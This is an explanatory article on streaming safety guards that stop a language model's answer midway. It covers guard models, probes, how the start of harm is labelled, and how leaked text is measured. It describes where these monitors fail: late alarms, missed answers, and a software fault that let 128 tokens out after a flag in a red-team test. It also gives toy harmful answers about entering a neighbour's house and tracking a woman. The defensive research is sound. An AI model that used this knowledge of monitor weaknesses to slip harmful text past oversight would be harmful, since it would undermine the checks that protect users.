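# How much harmful text escapes before a mid-stream safeguard stops a language model

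## Streamed answers and the checks that watch them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Most chat products show each token on the screen moments after the model produces it. The companies behind these products add safeguards, some of which check an answer as the model writes it and stop it midway if it turns harmful. These safeguards can act only once there is something to detect, and by then some of the harmful text may already be on the reader's screen. That text is called leakage. How much can leak depends first on how answers reach the reader and where the checks are placed.

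### One token at a time

The model starts from the user's request and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. The part of the answer generated so far is called the prefix, and it is the only part of the answer that a mid-stream check can examine.

Streaming means sending an answer to the user token by token while the model is still generating the rest. In *Streaming API responses*, a guide for software developers, OpenAI gives the wait for long answers as the reason to stream them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat streaming as a requirement because they consider a safeguard hard to deploy if it makes users wait for the first token. OpenAI also warns in its guide that partial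 answers are harder to moderate than complete ones.

### Where a check can stand

A company can check the request, the finished answer, or the answer as it grows.

A check on the request can run before the model writes anything, so a blocked request leaks nothing. But a harmless request can get a harmful answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the technical report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, gives the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The model may also be working from web pages or documents that the user didn't write, and these can contain instructions.

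Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers for *From Judgment to Interference*. Of the 12,837 harmful answers, 160 followed harmless requests, and a perfect check on requests would have let all 160 through. It would also have blocked 6,091 harmful requests that drew harmless answers, about a third of all the harmful requests. Blocking these would often have lost little, because a harmless answer to a harmful request is often just the model's own refusal. The proportions are a poor guide to ordinary use because Li and colleagues added harmful answers from a model without safety training.

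A check on the finished answer can judge the whole text, but either the reader must wait for the check, or the product streams the answer and withdraws it if it fails, by which time the reader may have read it. Developers who request OpenAI's moderation scores along with an answer get them only once the full text is available. A separate OpenAI toolkit of safeguards makes the reader wait by default. Its documentation page, *Streaming vs Blocking*, recommends this where compliance is critical and warns that with streaming, violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger".

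Checking an answer as it streams can stop the rest of a harmful answer without making the reader wait for the end, but it cannot recall text already on the screen. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has a mode that works this way, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. It sends each chunk of text to the user immediately and scans it in the background, so a bad result blocks only later chunks. (Bedrock's default mode holds each chunk until the scan is complete, which adds some delay.) The check need not run at every token. *SentGuard* (2026) argues for judging whole sentences because single tokens carry only fragments of meaning and lead to unstable decisions.

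Providers often use several of these checks at once. Sharma and colleagues, for example, describe a system with one classifier that checks requests and another that monitors the answer as the model writes it.

### From a score to a stop

A streaming guard is software that monitors an answer as the model generates it. The guard scores each new prefix, usually with a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of harm. The answer continues while the scores stay below a threshold the operator set in advance, and the guard raises an alarm when a score reaches it. *FreoStream* (2026) formalises the simplest version, in which each token is labelled safe or unsafe and the first unsafe label blocks everything after it.

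Guards differ in what their scores estimate, which affects how much harmful text leaks. Lenin and colleagues train theirs to give the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, so it has nothing to flag until some harmful text exists. Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict, from any prefix, whether the full answer will be harmful. This kind of guard can in principle raise an alarm earlier, but it will sometimes be wrong about how a stopped answer would have continued.

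A single threshold is also fragile because a guard has many chances to fire wrongly. Suppose it wrongly fires on one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. A real guard would not follow this formula, since neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, but false alarms do become more likely as answers get longer. Many designs therefore require more than one high score. Li and colleagues count the tokens that their monitor judges harmful and stop the answer when the count reaches a limit set by the operator. HaloGuard 2.0 fires on one token with a score of at least 0.975, or on two tokens in a row with scores of at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues deliberately kept the single-token rule, because a rule that requires a long run of high scores can never fire on a harmful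 answer of one to three tokens. Such answers are so rare in most test sets that these misses would not show up in the average results.

When a check raises an alarm, the surrounding application has to act on it. It can halt the stream, replace the rest of the answer with a safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. *PGuard* (2026) also allows for redirecting, in which the system steers the model elsewhere while it continues writing. Anthropic's service halts the stream. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the customer's software receives a notice that the answer ended in a refusal, and it has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, before the user can continue. In the sample response there, the notice arrives with a short piece of text from the interrupted answer, and the customer decides what to do with that text.

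A system can fail to stop a response even when its guard correctly flags harmful content. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their system, and one of the resulting reports seemed to show a universal method for defeating it. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which delivered up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged harmful content.

### Guard models and probes

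Some streaming guards are guard models, which are separate language models that take in the conversation as text and classify it. They are generally much smaller than the models they protect. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. The user's request goes to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. If the guard allows the request, the chatbot begins its answer, and the guard labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as the chatbot produces it. The Qwen Team offers this guard in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

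A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that takes as input the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. The chatbot has to compute these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up to the earlier paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters. Some classifiers of this type are larger. In *Kelp*, a paper from Alibaba, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use one with 20 million parameters and a running memory of how the risk has developed, and still report less than half a millisecond of delay per token.

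A probe's drawback is that it works with only one model. Unlike a guard model, which needs only the text, a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a chatbot over the internet does not normally have. Its builders must also train a new probe when the model changes.

In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, a probe scores every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a guard model. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system flags the conversation. In a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Besides saving compute, the pairing reduces shared errors. On attempted attacks, the probe's errors overlapped less with a guard model's than two guard models' errors did with each other.

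### Errors of judgement and errors of timing

Every classifier of this sort makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm on an answer that is harmless throughout. A miss is a harmful answer that never triggers the guard, so all of its harmful text gets out. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Even a small false-alarm rate matters, because most traffic is harmless. The 2025 version of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the reasons it was hard to deploy.

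Streaming adds two timing errors, as Lenin and colleagues point out. Suppose an answer begins "If you need to open a front door without the key, start by". It may continue with advice to call a locksmith and have proof of address ready, or with advice to a burglar. A guard that fires at this point may cut off an answer that would have stayed harmless, but if it waits for more text, the first harmful instructions may already be on the screen when it fires.

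When a guard stops a harmless answer too soon, the false alarm is very hard to discover afterwards, because the text that would have proved the guard wrong is never generated. *FreoStream* lists the refusal of sensitive but harmless answers among the main weaknesses of streaming guards and attributes it to the guard's inability to see the text still to come. Training can make the problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues consider two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which ends badly. If the training data label every token with the final outcome, the guard learns to score the shared opening at one half. To correct this, they use a loss function that penalizes a low score on such an opening almost not at all, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

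Firing too late is easier to overlook because common tests do not record it. When Lenin and colleagues score their guard on benchmarks, they count an answer as caught if the rule fires anywhere in it. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat an attack as defeated if the classifier fires at any point, and they concede in a footnote that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Under that scoring, an alarm in the last sentence of a harmful answer counts the same as one in the first, even though the reader has by then seen most of the answer. How much harmful text the reader has seen depends on where the harmful part begins, called the onset, which is harder to determine than it may seem.

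An early alarm can mean that a guard is judging the request rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues built pairs in which the same request has a safe answer and an unsafe one, so a guard can tell them apart only by reading the answer. A guard they trained on conventional data handled just 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. Nearly every harmful answer in such data is harmful from its first token, and the guard had learned to judge the request and ignore the answer. Such a guard would let very little harmful text through, but it would also stop refusals and harmless explanations at the first word.

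### Who is reading

The harm from a late alarm depends on the reader. Some readers ask an ordinary question and get abuse or a graphic passage they did not want. For them the exposure is itself the harm, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) dates it from the appearance of a single unsafe token. Stopping the answer after the first harmful sentence still spares them the rest, and even withdrawing the text a second later does some good.

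The other kind of reader is trying to extract the content. Sharma and colleagues designed their system against a non-expert who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They say this person needs correct, highly detailed answers to the vast majority of the questions involved, so a stray sentence helps little. They scored the answers attackers obtained by whether they contained at least half the technical detail an unguarded model would give. But this reader can save the stream as it arrives, so withdrawing the text changes nothing, and can ask the same question again in other words. How much a leak helps this reader depends on what the tokens contain, and a short run of them may contain a lot. In Anthropic's test, the 128 tokens that slipped out after the flag made one attack look like a complete success until someone investigated.

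## Where the harmful part of an answer begins

The onset is the first token of the part that makes an answer harmful. Labellers need a rule to find that token, and research groups use different rules.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away, and the model answers: "Entering without permission is illegal, so take this as background. Many people hide a spare key somewhere near the door. Look under the mat and then inside the meter box." Each sentence has ten words, and the first is a harmless warning. The harm might begin at word 11, with the hint that a key is probably nearby, or at word 21, with the instruction to look for it. A more lenient reader might say the answer gives a burglar nothing useful before word 24, "mat".

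### Five labelling rules

Lenin and colleagues place the onset at the first character of the earliest span that makes the answer unsafe under their written policy. Anything before the span, such as a caveat or a restatement of the question, counts as safe. To find the onsets in their first training set, they had a judge quote the first harmful span word for word, then located the quote in the answer. For about half of the harmful answers in their second set, they generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they know where the two join. The harm may start after the join, though. A continuation that begins "With that in mind, the first thing you will need is" has about a dozen tokens before anything harmful.

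Qwen3GuardTest, a public test set from the makers of Qwen3Guard, labels the sentence in which the harmful part of an answer begins. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) tested their own streaming guard on 813 harmful answers from this set. In 91 per cent of them, the labelled sentence is the first one. Such a sentence typically opens with neutral words, which leaves the exact onset token undefined, so Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes at any point up to the end of the sentence. This rule is tolerant, because a guard scores the same whether it fires on the first word of the answer or when almost the whole harmful sentence is out.

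*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen Team labelled the training data for its streaming guard. Several language models continue each prefix of a harmful answer, and a guard model judges the completed answers. The prefix counts as risky if the guard model judges at least 85 per cent of them unsafe or controversial. The Qwen Team chose this threshold because it agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments. Used alone, this test can flag text too early, since language models sometimes continue a harmless opening into something harmful. A large model therefore judges each risky prefix as it stands, under instructions not to guess what follows. The onset is the first token at which both tests classify the text as unsafe.

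Kavumba and colleagues object that such a boundary depends on the models that write and judge the continuations. A model that refuses readily will turn many dangerous openings into safe answers, and a model with little safety training will do the opposite. For training, their method labels each prefix with the average harmfulness of the continuations written for it, instead of marking an onset. They acknowledge that this average also depends on which models write the continuations, so they use a mixture of four to reduce the influence of any single one.

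*NExT-Guard* used human annotators to mark every token with explicitly risky content in 300 answers, and the first marked token became the onset. The answers came from public benchmarks and were selected because their unsafe part is easy to locate, so they are a poor guide to how well people would agree on difficult answers.

In their work on Kelp, Li and colleagues asked Kimi-K2, a large language model, to find the first harmful word in each answer, and they recorded its position. They report that Kimi-K2 agreed with human labels 97 per cent of the time when judging whether whole answers were harmful, which is a different task from finding the first harmful word.

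The table applies the five rules to the answer about the spare key. None of these groups labelled this example, so the positions are plausible readings of each rule.

| Rule | Source | Likely start in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First character of the harmful span | Lenin and colleagues | Word 11 or 21, depending on what the judge quotes |
| Harmful sentence | Qwen3GuardTest, as used by Kavumba and colleagues | Second or third sentence, exact word undefined |
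| Earliest prefix that both tests find unsafe | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | About word 24, where the text first names a hiding place |
| First token that people mark as explicitly risky | *NExT-Guard* | Word 21 or 24 |
| First harmful word, chosen by a model | Li and colleagues | "key" (16), "Look" (21) or "mat" (24) |

### Why two groups found opposite patterns

Li and colleagues found the first harmful word among the first ten positions in only 1.25 per cent of answers. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, by contrast, 141,599 of 144,721 harmful answers, or 97.8 per cent, are harmful from the first token. Which answers the two groups chose and how they defined the start of harm probably both contribute to the gap.

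The answers came from different kinds of model. Lenin and colleagues wanted plenty of harmful examples, so they included models with reduced safety training, which tend to start fulfilling harmful requests immediately. Li and colleagues used ten widely deployed open models with their normal safety training, such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave these models requests from four safety benchmarks and, for the text-only requests, let them write up to 2,048 tokens. They write that harmful content from such models can be brief and come in the middle of an answer. Their example of a harmful answer opens with a disclaimer.

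The different definitions also lead to different results. Suppose an answer opens with "Sure, here is how to get into your neighbour's house without her noticing." A judge who has to quote the first harmful span may well quote the whole sentence, which puts the onset at the first character. A model that has to pick out one harmful word may skip this sentence and choose the first word of the instructions, which begin in the next one. The same answer counts as immediately harmful under the first rule but as harmful only after the tenth word under the second. The 91 per cent figure for Qwen3GuardTest is consistent with either finding, because a first sentence can be harmful without having a harmful word among its first ten.

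A difference in definition can move the onset by a sentence or so, but not easily by hundreds of tokens, and the position ranges that Li and colleagues use run past 1,000 tokens. Li and colleagues report that harm typically follows a harmless stretch. Where that stretch is long, the answers themselves must differ from those of Lenin and colleagues, unless Kimi-K2 overlooked earlier harm. Neither group applied the other's definition to its own answers, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the answers.

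Each figure also reflects the purpose it was produced for. Li and colleagues train their guard with a loss function that pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards harmless, and they counted early onsets to check that this was reasonable. They acknowledge that not every answer follows the pattern. Lenin and colleagues built their second set to stop their guard from judging only the request, and the share of its harmful answers that turn harmful partway through, 51.2 per cent, was a design choice. None of these figures measures where harm begins in a chatbot's answers in ordinary use. The Kelp answers are probably the closest, since they come from models as their makers released them, but the requests were written to provoke harmful answers.

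If every harmful answer in a test of a guard is harmful from its first token, no alarm on those answers can be premature, because nothing comes before the onset. Onset labels also add nothing to such data, since every token has the same label as the whole answer. Lenin and colleagues had labels only for whole answers when they trained the multilingual version of their guard, so they treated each of the 251,791 harmful answers in its training data as harmful from the start.

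### Refusals that turn into help

Some answers refuse and then comply. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that opens by declining to help but offering to explain the usual method, then lays out the procedure. Under their rule, the answer is unsafe despite the refusal, and the onset is where the procedure begins. The Qwen3Guard rule would probably give a similar result. Most continuations of that opening would be harmful, but a judge who sees only the opening has no procedure to object to yet.

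Li and colleagues gave Kimi-K2 less clear instructions for labelling whole answers. They told it to label an answer harmless if it refuses the request or warns about risks, and harmful if it contains prohibited content. An answer that refuses and then complies fits both instructions. If Kimi-K2 follows the first, the answer is labelled harmless and has no onset, so stopping it counts as a false alarm.

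The counts that Lenin and colleagues give are also odd. Their first set has 33,431 answers that partly refuse and partly comply, yet only 3,122 harmful answers in the whole set have any safe text before the harm. Many of the mixed answers may be harmless overall, or may comply first and refuse later. The judge may also have sometimes quoted from the very beginning of an answer and included the refusal. The published counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

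When an answer complies first and then refuses, its harmful part starts early but ends before the answer does. Most of these labels don't mark where it ends. In the training data for both HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard, every token after the onset counts as unsafe, including an apology in the last paragraph.

### Long lead-ins

A long harmless opening is easy to label if the harm then arrives abruptly, but much harder if the text drifts into it. Li and colleagues print an answer from Qwen3-8B that begins by calling the exercise hypothetical and defensive, then sets up an experiment for "understanding cyber threats", and ends with concrete technical steps, such as finding vulnerabilities and getting at customer data. Kelp's scores are between 0.24 and 0.48 during the disclaimer, rise to between 0.53 and 0.80 in the middle passage, and exceed 0.9 for the technical steps.

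Li and colleagues think a guard should be able to stop the answer in the middle passage, because the outline could become guidance for an attack if the model went into more detail. Someone who labels only explicit instructions as harmful would say the harm begins later. An alarm in the middle passage, which Li and colleagues present as a success, would then be premature. Lenin and colleagues concede that people sometimes disagree about where analysis becomes a usable procedure.

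Training can also leave out answers that turn harmful very late. Lenin and colleagues train on at most 2,048 tokens of input at a time, and they exclude an answer from the loss when that limit cuts off the harmful span. A guard therefore learns little from the answers that take longest to turn harmful.

### Text that is harmful only because of the request

The last two sentences about the spare key would be good advice for someone locked out of their own home. They help a burglar only because of what the user asked. Sometimes the answer has no harmful content of its own. If a user asks whether a particular woman lives at number 12, the answer "Yes" may be all a stalker needs. That one token is the onset and the whole answer, so a guard that needs even one more token to detect the harm will miss it.

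Labellers therefore need to see the request. Lenin and colleagues give their guard the request as context and score only the answer, but the formula for the judge in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* takes only the prefix of the answer as input. If the judge really works without the request, it will tend to place the onset too late in answers like these, or find none.

Kavumba and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which labellers apply a harmful answer's label to every token, even an opening "I" or "The". A rule that starts the harmful span at "Sure" comes close to this. One could argue for it because the word signals agreement to a harmful request, but the word gives the reader nothing to use.

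### Steps that are harmless one at a time

An answer about a private person might give her employer, then the station she uses, then the time she usually leaves work. Each fact may be harmless on its own, but together they let a stalker wait for her. None of the five rules was written for such answers, although *NExT-Guard* notes that the harmfulness of a token often depends on context far back in the text.

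A rule that looks for the first harmful word fails here because no single word is harmful. A judge who quotes a span could start at the employer, where the harmful combination begins, or at the departure time, which completes it. The Qwen3Guard rule handles this case better than the others because its judge considers the whole prefix and can find the third fact unsafe given the first two. But leakage counted from that point leaves out the employer and the station, which the reader already has. Whether this count is fair depends on how easily the reader could find the remaining fact elsewhere.

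The facts may also be spread across separate answers in a long conversation, so there may be no onset in any single answer. HaloGuard 2.0 scores one answer at a time, and Lenin and colleagues list scoring whole conversations as future work.

### When judges disagree

When two judges disagree on an answer in the first HaloGuard training set, Lenin and colleagues give it no onset and leave it out of the loss. This keeps doubtful labels out of the guard's training, but it may make onsets look clearer than they are. The counts of immediate and later onsets in that set add up to the total number of harmful answers, so the contested answers seem to be missing from the total. If judges disagree most about answers that turn harmful gradually, the true share of immediate onsets is lower than 97.8 per cent.

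When the continuations look dangerous but the judge rates the prefix safe, the Qwen3Guard rule labels the token safe and moves on to the next one. This makes the labelled onsets later, so guards look faster when their delay is measured from these labels. The Kelp analysis uses a single judge, so disagreement of this kind never shows up.

People also disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors from an intermediate version of their guard, mostly on public benchmarks. They attributed 19.4 per cent to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1 per cent to policy differences, with some errors in both groups. They were judging their own product, so they may have been generous to it. The Qwen Team handles policy differences with the "controversial" label. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial answers as unsafe, or in loose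 mode, which counts them as safe. In loose mode, a controversial answer therefore has no harmful onset.

### What a shift of ten tokens does

The detection delay is the number of tokens from the onset to the alarm, so moving the onset changes the delay by the same amount. Suppose a guard fires at word 26 of the spare-key answer and each word counts as one token. The delay is 15 tokens if the onset is labeled at word 11, but only 5 if it is labeled at word 21. If the guard fired at word 18 instead, it would be 7 tokens late under the first label and 3 tokens early under the second.

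Moving the labelled onset by ten tokens matters little for a slow guard, since a delay of 210 tokens is much like one of 200, but it matters a great deal for a fast one. If two guards both fire after the onset on the same answers, moving the onset doesn't change the gap between them. Results from different test sets are harder to compare, because two labelling rules may agree on where the harm begins in one answer and differ by a paragraph in the next.

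This may help to explain why two findings about the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard differ. Kavumba and colleagues count most of its alarms as on time, whereas *NExT-Guard* reports that it systematically stops answers too early. The two tests used different answers and different timing rules. An alarm before the first explicitly risky token is premature in the *NExT-Guard* test, but it would be on time under a rule that only requires it to come before the sentence ends.

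Studies also measure position in different units. Language models differ in how they split text into tokens, so Kavumba and colleagues convert all alarm positions to Qwen's tokens before they compare guards. *NExT-Guard* reports positions as a share of the answer's length. On that scale, ten tokens are 10 per cent of a 100-token answer and 1 per cent of a 1,000-token answer.

Mislabeling the onset can also make the guard slower to detect harm. When an answer turns harmful partway through, Lenin and colleagues give the tokens within 16 positions of the onset five times the normal weight in the first training phase and three times in the second. If a label puts the onset ten tokens too late, the guard is trained to score the first ten harmful tokens as safe, and the extra weight reinforces that error.

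## How leakage is measured

Leakage in a single answer is the number of tokens from the onset to the last token the reader receives. Suppose the answer would be N tokens long if nothing stopped it. Its onset is at token o, and the guard raises the alarm at token a. Another c tokens get out before the stop takes effect, and the product holds the latest B tokens back from the reader. Then

leakage = max(0, min(N, a + c − B) − o + 1).

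If the guard never fires, the whole harmful part gets out, and leakage is N − o + 1.

### What each term stands for

The sum a + c − B is the position of the last token on the reader's screen when the stream stops. Taking the minimum with N keeps this position inside the answer, and the maximum makes leakage zero when the stream stops before the onset.

If each word in the 30-word answer about the spare key counts as one token, the onset is at word 21, where the instruction to look begins. If the guard fires at word 26 and the stream stops at once, the six harmful words "Look under the mat and then" have leaked. If three more words get out before the stop, nine have leaked and only "box" is missing. If the product also holds back the latest ten words, the last word on the screen is word 19, so nothing harmful has leaked.

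The formula adds 1 because the onset token itself counts. The detection delay is a − o, so a product that shows every token immediately leaks at least one token more than the delay. Even if the guard fires on the onset token, with a delay of zero, the reader still sees that token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking each token before releasing it, which amounts to a B of 1.

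Any error in the onset label carries over into the leakage figure. Some leakage is unavoidable for a guard that waits for evidence. Lenin and colleagues describe a "temporal boundary", the point in an answer where there is enough evidence to step in. If that point comes a few tokens after the onset, those tokens leak however good the guard is, unless the product holds them back.

The alarm position depends partly on how often the guard runs. Wei and colleagues ran the baseline guard models once every ten tokens on two of their test sets. If the harm begins at token 11 and the next check comes at token 20, even a perfect guard leaks ten tokens.

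The c tokens leak while the guard computes its score and the rest of the software reacts. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they timed. The fastest needed about a quarter of the time that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to write one token, and the slowest needed nearly all of it. A guard that needs longer than the model takes per token falls behind. The guard in *SentGuard* takes 36 milliseconds per check on average, in which time a model writing 160 tokens per second produces almost six tokens. SentGuard withholds text until it has checked it, but a product that shows text immediately would leak these tokens. A software fault can add far more, as in Anthropic's test, where one added 128 tokens.

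Benchmark tests rarely capture such delays, because researchers often replay stored answers through the guard instead of stopping a live stream. Wei and colleagues do this for their benchmark scores, as do Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) in *Run One, Get Two*. Anyone who calculates leakage from these results assumes that c is zero.

Each token held back reduces leakage by one token, until leakage reaches zero, but makes the reader wait longer. Holding text back doesn't help when the safeguard misses a harmful answer, because the product releases the held tokens once the answer ends without an alarm.

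The length N depends partly on the limit the tester sets. Wei and colleagues cut answers off at 512 tokens in their case studies, but two of the benchmarks they use allow 2,048, so a miss can leak four times as much in one test as in another. The formula also counts everything after the onset as harmful. If an answer complies at first and refuses later, the tester should replace N with the position where the harmful part ends, provided the labels mark it.

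An alarm raised before the harmful text begins usually gives zero leakage. A guard that stops every answer at its first harmless word also gets zero leakage, so a leakage figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### One miss among five answers

Suppose a test has five harmful answers, each with a harmful part of 200 tokens. The guard catches four of them after 5, 5, 10 and 20 tokens have leaked. It misses the fifth, which leaks all 200. The mean leakage is 10 tokens over the four caught answers and 48 tokens over all five. The miss accounts for 200 of the 240 leaked tokens, or 83 per cent.

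Faster alarms would hardly help this guard. If it stopped the four caught answers before any harmful token got out, the mean over all five would fall only from 48 to 40. If it instead caught the fifth answer after 10 tokens, the mean would fall to 10. In general, with a miss rate of m,

mean leakage = (1 − m) × mean leakage of caught answers + m × mean harmful length of missed answers.

With a miss rate of 5 per cent and harmful parts of 1,000 tokens, the misses alone add 50 tokens to the mean.

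The mean is unstable in small tests because a few answers account for most of the leaked tokens. Suppose a guard misses 5 per cent of harmful answers in the long run, and a tester tries it on 100 answers with 200 harmful tokens each. By chance alone, the number of misses would usually vary between one and nine, which would add between 2 and 18 tokens to the mean.

A median is more stable than a mean, but only because it is insensitive to the size of the largest leaks. In the five-answer example, if the guard had also missed the answer that leaked 20 tokens, the median over all answers would have stayed at 10 tokens, while the mean would have risen from 48 to 84. A median over only the caught answers can improve when the guard gets worse. The second miss would have lowered it from 7.5 tokens to 5, because the slowest catch would no longer be counted.

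Zibakhsh and colleagues compare the median detection delays of three guards but do not state whether the medians include harmful answers that a guard missed. Their results suggest that missed answers are excluded. At the strictest setting, a probe called SingProbe caught 48.5 per cent of the harmful answers, with a median delay of 12 tokens. Because it missed more than half, a median over all the harmful answers would almost certainly have been much longer. At a looser setting, their own guard, ToRA, caught 83.6 per cent, with a median delay of 5 tokens. If that median covers only the caught answers, it shows that ToRA raised an alarm within five tokens of the onset for at least about 42 per cent of all harmful answers, rather than at least half.

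### The same guard under different measures

Papers on streaming guards usually report something other than leakage. To compare their measures, suppose that each of the five answers opens with 50 harmless tokens, which makes it 250 tokens long, and that every sentence has ten tokens. The product shows text immediately and stops at the alarm. The four alarms then come at tokens 55, 55, 60 and 70, and the measures give these results:

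| Measure | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|
| Mean leakage, all answers | 48 tokens |
| Median detection delay, caught answers | 6.5 tokens |
| On time / late / missed | 60 / 20 / 20 per cent |
| Detection within two sentences | 0 per cent |
| Detection within six sentences | 60 per cent |
| Mean first detected sentence | 6.25 |
| Share of the answer read before the alarm, caught answers | 24 per cent |
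| Harmful answers with zero leakage | 0 per cent |
| Attack success rate, if any alarm defeats the attack | 20 per cent |

**Median delay at a fixed false-alarm budget.** The tester sets the threshold so that the guard flags no more than a chosen share of harmless answers (the budget), then runs the guard on harmful answers and takes the median of a − o. Zibakhsh and colleagues use budgets of 5 and 1 per cent and set their thresholds on 1,703 harmless answers. Fixing the budget makes guards comparable, since a guard could otherwise shorten its delay by flagging almost everything. The budget holds only for answers like those used to set the threshold. At the 5 per cent threshold, ToRA flagged 8.3 per cent of the harmless answers from another dataset, BeaverTails. The median also doesn't show the misses or how late the slowest alarms are.

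Kavumba and colleagues sort the 813 harmful answers from Qwen3GuardTest into three groups: on time, late and missed. An alarm is on time if it comes by the end of the labelled sentence, even if it is premature, and late if it comes afterwards. Two on-time alarms in a 40-token sentence can differ by as much as 39 leaked tokens, and a late alarm may be late by one token or by 500. The counts do show how many harmful answers were missed.

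Zibakhsh and colleagues use the same 813 answers but measure the delay from the onset, apparently the start of the labelled sentence. The same alarm can therefore be on time in one paper and 30 tokens late in the other. They also count exact hits, which are first alarms inside the labelled sentence. ToRA caught 83.6 per cent of the answers but had exact hits on only 75.6 per cent. On about 8 per cent of the answers, its first alarm came before or after that sentence.

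Every answer in this test is harmful, so a guard that flags every answer gets a perfect score. Kavumba and colleagues check for such guards with a separate set of harmless answers whose wording resembles that of harmful requests.

*SentGuard* uses two measures, **detection within k sentences** and **mean first detected sentence**. The first is the share of all harmful answers on which the guard fires by the end of sentence k, so missed answers lower it. The second is the average position of the first alarm, counting only detected answers. Suppose one guard catches ten answers, five in the first sentence and five in the fifth, while another catches only the five early ones. Their means are 3 and 1, so the second guard looks better on this measure even though it misses five answers that the first guard catches.

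Both measures count from the start of the answer rather than from the onset of harm. In the five-answer example, the harm begins in the sixth sentence, so any detection within the first two sentences would be premature. A test that reports only early detection would still count it as a success. The sentences in *SentGuard* are also shorter than ordinary sentences, because its software splits text at commas as well as at full stops. The average piece in its timing analysis has about ten tokens.

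Leakage can be measured as the share of an answer that the guard reads before it raises the alarm, but this share depends on the answer's length. *SentGuard* reports that its guard needed 26.7 per cent of the answer on BeaverTails but only 4.7 per cent on WildGuardTest, another public test set. The shares differ because the WildGuardTest answers are longer. Stopping early saved 64 tokens per answer on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest, which implies that the guard had read about 23 tokens in the first case and 22 in the second. These estimates are rough, because an average of shares need not equal the share calculated from averages.

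The share also means little unless the point where harm begins is known. In their analysis for Kelp, Li and colleagues found that harmful text usually follows a harmless stretch. A guard that fires after 20 tokens of such an answer may look efficient when it has fired on harmless text.

*NExT-Guard* compares the distribution of alarm positions with the distribution of human onset labels, both measured as shares of the answer's length. It does not compare each alarm with the onset in the same answer, so early and late errors can cancel out. Suppose the harm begins 20 per cent of the way into one answer and 60 per cent of the way into another. A guard that fires at 60 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second matches the distribution perfectly, although one alarm is 40 percentage points late and the other is 40 points early.

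The **share of harmful answers with zero leakage** suits readers for whom any exposure is harm. The closest published example comes from video. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that shows a video in short chunks while generating the rest. It defines exposure as the number of harmful frames shown before the stop. If the safeguard misses a harmful video, all of that video's harmful frames count. This matches the leakage formula except that it leaves out harmless frames after the onset.

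With no safeguard, 21.9 per cent of the unsafe streams in their test had zero exposure, presumably because the generator did not always produce the harm that the prompt asked for. The share of streams with zero exposure therefore needs to be compared with the unguarded figure. It also does not measure how much leaked in the other streams. An image classifier that examined 16 frames per second left 74.3 per cent of the streams with zero exposure, but viewers saw 9.36 harmful frames on average. The guard that Cao and colleagues built, when it halted streams by itself, did worse on the share (71.1 per cent) but better on the average (6.61 frames). The confidence intervals of the two averages overlap, so the reversal may not hold up in a larger test, but the definitions allow the two measures to rank guards differently.

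The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed despite the safeguards, and it depends on what counts as success. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as defeated if it triggers any alarm. By that standard, one attack in the five-answer example succeeded. If leaking 20 tokens is enough for success, two succeeded, and if leaking five is enough, all of them did. Cao and colleagues propose replacing this measure with exposure for streamed video.

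The detection rate is the share of harmful answers on which the guard fires at any point, so it does not measure how early the guard fires. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their main score, Streaming F1, which combines misses and false alarms. A guard can have a high detection rate and still fire late. For example, an early version of ToRA, trained without onset labels, caught 85.0 per cent of harmful answers at the 5 per cent budget, slightly more than the final version, but its median delay was 25 tokens instead of 5. The early version's figures come from a single training run.

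### Why tokens are not harm

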